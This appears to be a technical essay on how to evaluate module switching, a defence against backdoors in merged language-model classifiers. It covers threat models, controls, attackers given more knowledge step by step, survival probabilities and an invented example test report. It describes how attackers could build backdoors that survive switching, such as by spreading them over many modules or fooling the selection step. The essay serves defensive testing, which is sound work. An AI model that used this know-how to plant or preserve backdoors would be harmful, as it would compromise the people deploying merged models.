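A defender should design backdoors to survive switching, plant them in test models, and measure how often they still work as the attacker learns more about the defence, up to the exact switching plan. Before testing, the defender has to write down the security claim. The defender also has to run controls that show the attacks are strong enough to test that claim. Li and colleagues took some of these steps when they tested module switching (MSD), and general checklists for evaluating defences cover most of the others.

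The film-review company can't run this test on the suspect classifier because it doesn't know the trigger, so it has to use stand-in classifiers with triggers it chooses itself.

### Write the claim before the first experiment

Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without such a description, they argue, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. The company's description might be:

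- **Goals.** The attacker wants reviews with a trigger to receive a label of its choice, "negative" or "positive". It may use any kind of trigger.
- **Capabilities.** It uploads one classifier and controls that classifier's data, training and weights. It can train 50 versions and upload the best.
- **Knowledge.** It knows everything about the defence except what the company lists as secret.

The company also needs a limit on the attack success rate (ASR), preferably set as a number of points above the benign floor. On Li and colleagues' film-review models, a flat limit of 10% would pass a partly working rare-word backdoor (floor 4.1%) but fail a clean model tested with the sentence-structure trigger (floor 16.5%). The company should set its utility margin at the same time, using plain averaging of the same models as the baseline.

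The attacker must also stay within the description, because Carlini and colleagues don't count an attack as breaking a defence if it goes outside the defence's stated limits. This gives defenders a reason to set narrow limits, so the company should exclude only what it can prevent. It can exclude collusion if it trained the partner model itself, but it can't exclude low poisoning rates.

The defender then freezes its settings, such as the search length and the number of clean examples, before anyone builds an attack. Abad and colleagues list biased choices of settings as a common fault in backdoor evaluations. A defender who keeps adjusting the search until an attack fails has fitted the defence to that attack.

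### Controls

| Control | What it tells the tester |
|---|---|
| Switch modules between clean models only | The cost in clean utility, and the benign floor of a switched model |
| Test each backdoored model alone | Whether the attack works without a defence and the model passes ordinary accuracy checks |
| Test every source model on every trigger | Whether two sources share a backdoor by accident |
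| Average the same models | What switching adds to a simpler defence |
| Run a wide range of fixed attacks | The ASR that an informed attacker should at least match |

Results from Li and colleagues show why it is worth testing every source model on every trigger. They merged two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with a BadNet backdoor and one with PhysicalBA, which uses a physical object as its trigger. The two backdoors had nearly identical ASRs under all four merging methods: 39.5% each after averaging, 43.1% after TIES, 72.2% after DARE, and 18.5% and 18.4% after MSD. With each of the other partners, BadNet's ASR after averaging was only 10% to 19%. The two models may respond to nearly the same trigger, which would make this an accidental test of collusion. Running each model on the other's trigger before the merge would show whether they do.

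The fixed attacks should be varied as well as numerous. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) found that several defences had been tested on too narrow a range of attack settings. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) studies defences that fail even without an adaptive attacker, because they are sensitive to the dataset, the task, the model's architecture or their own settings.

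MSD's results vary with the model architecture. Li and colleagues used the same plan to merge a BadNet model with a synonym model in three architectures. The mean attack success rate (ASR) was 40.4% in RoBERTa-large, 60.8% in DeBERTa-v3-large and 67.6% in BERT-large. The tester should therefore use the architecture the company will deploy, and vary the trigger type, poisoning rate, target label and length of training.

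### Raise the attacker's knowledge one step at a time

Each row below adds one piece of knowledge to the row above it.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker aims for |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | A backdoor that works in the uploaded model |
| That the defender switches modules | A backdoor that survives the loss of about half its modules |
| How the defender searches for plans and selects a candidate | A backdoor that survives most plans the search produces, and a dangerous candidate that looks safe |
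| Which partner models the defender uses | The same, with those particular partners |
| The exact plan | A backdoor that survives that plan |

The difference in attack success rate (ASR) between neighbouring rows shows how much protection each secret provides. If the tester compared only fixed attacks with an attacker who knows the exact plan, and ASR rose by 40 points, the company wouldn't know whether to hide the plan, the partner models or both.

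An informed attacker can still use simpler attacks, so the result for each row is the highest ASR from any attack in that row or an earlier one.

For defences that make random choices, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the choice first, checking that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restoring the randomness. A tester of MSD should therefore start with an attacker who knows the plan the defender will actually use, the case missing from Li and colleagues' test. The attacker may not know which of the two candidates the defender will keep, so the tester should record ASR for both.

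Tramèr and colleagues began each evaluation by reading the paper for reasons the defence might fail, then designed attacks around those reasons. MSD rests on at least three assumptions that a tester could target: that the backdoor depends on connections the plan will cut, that the partner's modules won't restore them, and that the selection step can recognise the safer candidate. Li and colleagues' informed attacker targeted only the connections. A full test needs an attack on each assumption and one that targets them all together.

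### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

A low ASR supports the defence only if the attack could have produced a high one. The simplest check is to compare the attacker who knows the exact plan with the best fixed attack. If the informed attacker does worse, the tester has learned little about the defence, because the attacker made poor use of the plan.

Carlini and colleagues offer further checks, although they warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. They wrote it for adversarial examples, but much of it carries over to attacks on weights:

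| Advice for adversarial examples | Version for module switching |
|---|---|
| Give the attacker the whole defence, end to end | Let the attacker run the search, the merge and the selection step, and measure the result |
| Check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't help | Double the training time and the number of versions the attacker may train |
| Plot success against the size of the change to the image | Plot ASR against the number of modules taken from the suspect model |
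| Try a new attack on deliberately broken models | Try it on a plan that takes nearly every module from the suspect model |
| Prepare the attack on a similar substitute model | Prepare the backdoor with partners other than the defender's |

The plot of ASR against the number of modules taken from the suspect model is particularly useful. ASR must equal the undefended rate when all 144 modules of RoBERTa-large come from the suspect model, and should equal the partner's own rate when none do. The values between these endpoints show how close the defence is to failing, much as Path-ASR does for blends of two sets of weights. If ASR has already dropped to its floor when the partner supplies only ten modules, the backdoor is so fragile that its failure at 72 modules is weak evidence about the plan.

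The tester can also run the new attack against other defences, as *From Parameters to Feature Space* did with the attack it designed against its own defence, LFPM. The table gives the ASR on the targeted task, in per cent.

| Defence | Ordinary BadMerging | Adapted to LFPM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Subtracting a backdoor vector | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| SAU | 63.0 | 99.2 |
| SAM | 10.0 | 32.3 |
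| PAM | 4.4 | 18.1 |
| LFPM | 0.5 | 2.4 |

(SAU repairs a finished model by training it on adversarial examples.)

The adapted attack did better against every defence, while the average clean accuracy of the undefended merge fell only from 63.6% to 62.7%. It was therefore a stronger attack in general, so a weak test is unlikely to explain LFPM's low figure. But LFPM's own designers built the attack, so it may not be the strongest possible one against LFPM.

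Some of the checklist doesn't carry over to backdoor attacks. Carlini and colleagues count an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it, because the attacker can pick a different attack for each image. A backdoor attacker must choose one model to upload, so the relevant figure is the highest ASR of any single model. Counting success per input makes sense only if that model has several triggers, because the attacker can then choose the best one for each review.

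They also recommend publishing the trained models so that others can check the results, which is bad advice for backdoored models. A classifier with a backdoor that survives switching is a working attack, and anyone who obtained it could upload it to a public hub under another name. Testers should keep these models on a machine isolated from public hubs and the company's working systems, and delete them after the evaluation. They can still publish the defence code, the clean models, the plans they used only for testing and the result for each test review. An outside reviewer can repeat the attack on the isolated machine.

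### Separating switching, selection and secrecy

MSD's protection could come from the switching itself, from the choice between two candidates or from the attacker's ignorance of the plan. The tester can estimate each contribution in percentage points:

switching = ASR after averaging − mean ASR of the two candidates

selection = mean ASR of the two candidates − ASR of the chosen candidate

secrecy = ASR when the attacker knows the plan − ASR when the attacker knows everything except the plan

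On Li and colleagues' six pairs of backdoored film-review models, switching lowered the mean ASR by 3 points and selection lowered it by another 5. The chosen candidates had a mean ASR of 32.4%. Perfect choices would have given 31.9%, so selection achieved about nine tenths of its possible gain. The figures for the rejected candidates show that choosing the worse candidate every time would have given 42.5%, which is higher than the 40.2% for averaging. An attacker who could always fool the selection step would therefore eliminate MSD's advantage over averaging on these models without making the backdoor itself more durable.

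The tester should report results for both candidates under every attack and count how often the selection step chose the worse one. The attacker should also design a new attack for each reduced version of the defence. An attack designed for the full defence may do poorly against switching alone, which would make switching look better than it is.

The tester could isolate a fourth contribution, that of the search, by comparing searched plans with random ones. Merging is quick enough to try hundreds of random plans on the same models.

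If secrecy turns out to provide most of the protection, the company would have to avoid the published plans, keep its own plan and the merged weights private, and run a new search if the plan leaked.

### What random plans can and cannot do

A simple calculation makes random plans look very safe. Suppose a backdoor works only if all k of its modules come from the suspect model, and each module comes independently from one of N models with equal probability. The backdoor then survives intact with probability

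(1/N)^k

With two models and four modules, a candidate has a 1/16 (6.25%) chance of containing the whole backdoor. With ten modules, the chance is about 0.1%. MSD produces two opposite candidates, so the chance that one of them contains the whole backdoor doubles, to 12.5% for four modules. The defender then depends on the selection step to reject that candidate.

Real plans don't choose each module independently. MSD tries to take 12 of the 24 Q matrices from each model. If the backdoor needs four particular Q matrices, the first has a 12 in 24 chance of coming from the suspect model, the next 11 in 23, and so on:

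(12/24) × (11/23) × (10/22) × (9/21) ≈ 4.7%

Balance alone makes little difference here. MSD's rules against taking connected modules from the same source can matter much more. In the extreme case where a plan alternates strictly between two models along a chain of modules, four modules at every second position would always come from the same model, while four neighbouring modules never would. The suspect model would supply all four of the alternate modules in half of such plans, not in 6.25%.

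The assumption that the backdoor needs every one of its modules is even less safe, because an attacker can try to spread a backdoor over many modules so that it works with only some of them. Suppose it occupies 20 modules. If it needed all 20, a random two-model plan would preserve it about once in a million times. If it needs any 8, it survives in 87% of plans. In 74% of plans, both candidates contain at least 8 of the modules, so the selection step has no safe candidate.

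These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many modules such a backdoor would need. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that a huge number of random choices may not make an attack with adversarial examples much harder, because an example that works for a moderate number of choices often works for the rest. The number of possible plans is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the tester has to measure how often backdoors survive.

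### How many plans to test

Suppose a share f of the plans that the search produces would let a particular backdoor exceed the ASR limit. The chance that a test of n random plans includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the defence fails on 10% of plans, the tester needs 29 plans for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it fails on 5%, the tester needs 59, and if it fails on 1%, 299. Li and colleagues tested their adapted backdoor on two replacement plans, which would reveal a 10% failure rate only 19% of the time. Searching for 29 plans would take one desktop computer about three days, and the merges would add less than eight minutes for each backdoored model.

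The plans must be new to the attacker and come from the same search the defender will use, run with new random seeds. If the tester tunes the backdoor on the same 29 plans, the result no longer shows how the backdoor would perform on an unseen plan.

Random sampling finds common failures but misses rare ones that an attacker might seek out. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. This is another reason to test against an attacker who knows the exact plan.

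The tester should report three summaries of the results, because they can differ greatly, for example when nine plans leave an ASR of 5% and a tenth leaves 95%.

- The mean is 14%. This is the share of triggered reviews that would succeed on average if many companies each drew their own plan.
- The highest ASR is 95%. This matters if the attacker can find out which company has the bad plan, or can influence the choice of plan. It is only the worst case among the plans tested, and testing more plans can only raise it.
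- The share of plans above a limit of 20% is one in ten. This estimates the risk for a company that draws one plan and can't check it.

A defence that left 14% under every plan would have the same mean, but no company would end up with an almost fully working backdoor.

Choosing a new plan for each release makes it more likely that at least one release fails. Suppose the company merges the same suspect classifier every month with a new plan, and 10% of plans fail. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. The attacker can detect a failure by sending a few triggered reviews to the company's classifier, and if the company publishes its models, the bad version may stay in circulation after the next release. Keeping one plan means taking the 10% risk only once, but a bad plan then stays in use and the attacker has longer to discover it. The company could keep the same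 plan until it has reason to think that somebody has learned it.

### A hypothetical test report

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company tests MSD on RoBERTa-large film-review classifiers, with one clean partner and a new plan for each merge. The attacker uploads one classifier, fully controls its training and may train 50 versions. Before the test, the company decides that ASR may be at most 10 points above the benign floor and that clean accuracy must be less than 1 point below that of plain averaging. It uses 29 new plans, 5,000 clean reviews and 5,000 triggered reviews for each trigger.

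The controls give these ASRs, in per cent:

| Control | Rare words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Benign floor, from switched clean models | 4 | 17 |
| Limit set by the company | 14 | 27 |
| Strongest adapted model, no defence | 100 | 97 |
| Strongest adapted model, plain averaging | 52 | 35 |

The main table shows the most successful attack for each state of knowledge. "Failures" are plans that leave ASR above the limit.

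| What the attacker knows | Rare words: mean ASR | Rare words: highest ASR | Rare words: failures | Sentence structure: mean ASR | Sentence structure: highest ASR | Sentence structure: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | 7 | 10 | 0 of 29 | 24 | 33 | 6 of 29 |
| The method, the search and the selection step | 8 | 11 | 0 of 29 | 28 | 41 | 14 of 29 |
| The partner model as well | 9 | 12 | 0 of 29 | 29 | 44 | 15 of 29 |
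| The exact plan as well | 64 | 97 | 24 of 29 | 70 | 95 | 27 of 29 |

The attacks pass the basic strength check, because attackers who know the plan achieve a far higher ASR than the best fixed attack does. Doubling the attacker's training budget changes the results by less than a point. The largest loss of clean accuracy compared with averaging is 0.4 points, and the upper end of its interval is 0.7, so the defence meets the utility margin.

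For rare words, the two candidates have a mean ASR of 21% when the attacker knows everything except the plan. Switching therefore lowers ASR by 31 points (52 − 21), and selection lowers it by another 12 (21 − 9). Keeping the plan secret lowers ASR by 55 points (64 − 9), so most of the protection disappears if the plan leaks.

These results would contradict a general statement that module switching withstands adaptive attacks. They would justify a narrower claim:

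> On RoBERTa-large film-review classifiers merged with one clean partner, module switching kept ASR within its 14% limit against every rare-word attack tested when the attacker did not know the plan. With 95% confidence, the strongest of these attacks would exceed the limit under fewer than 10% of new plans. Clean accuracy was less than 1 point below that of plain averaging. The defence failed against attackers who knew the plan and did not meet its limit for sentence-structure triggers. The tests did not cover collusion, and stronger attacks may exist.
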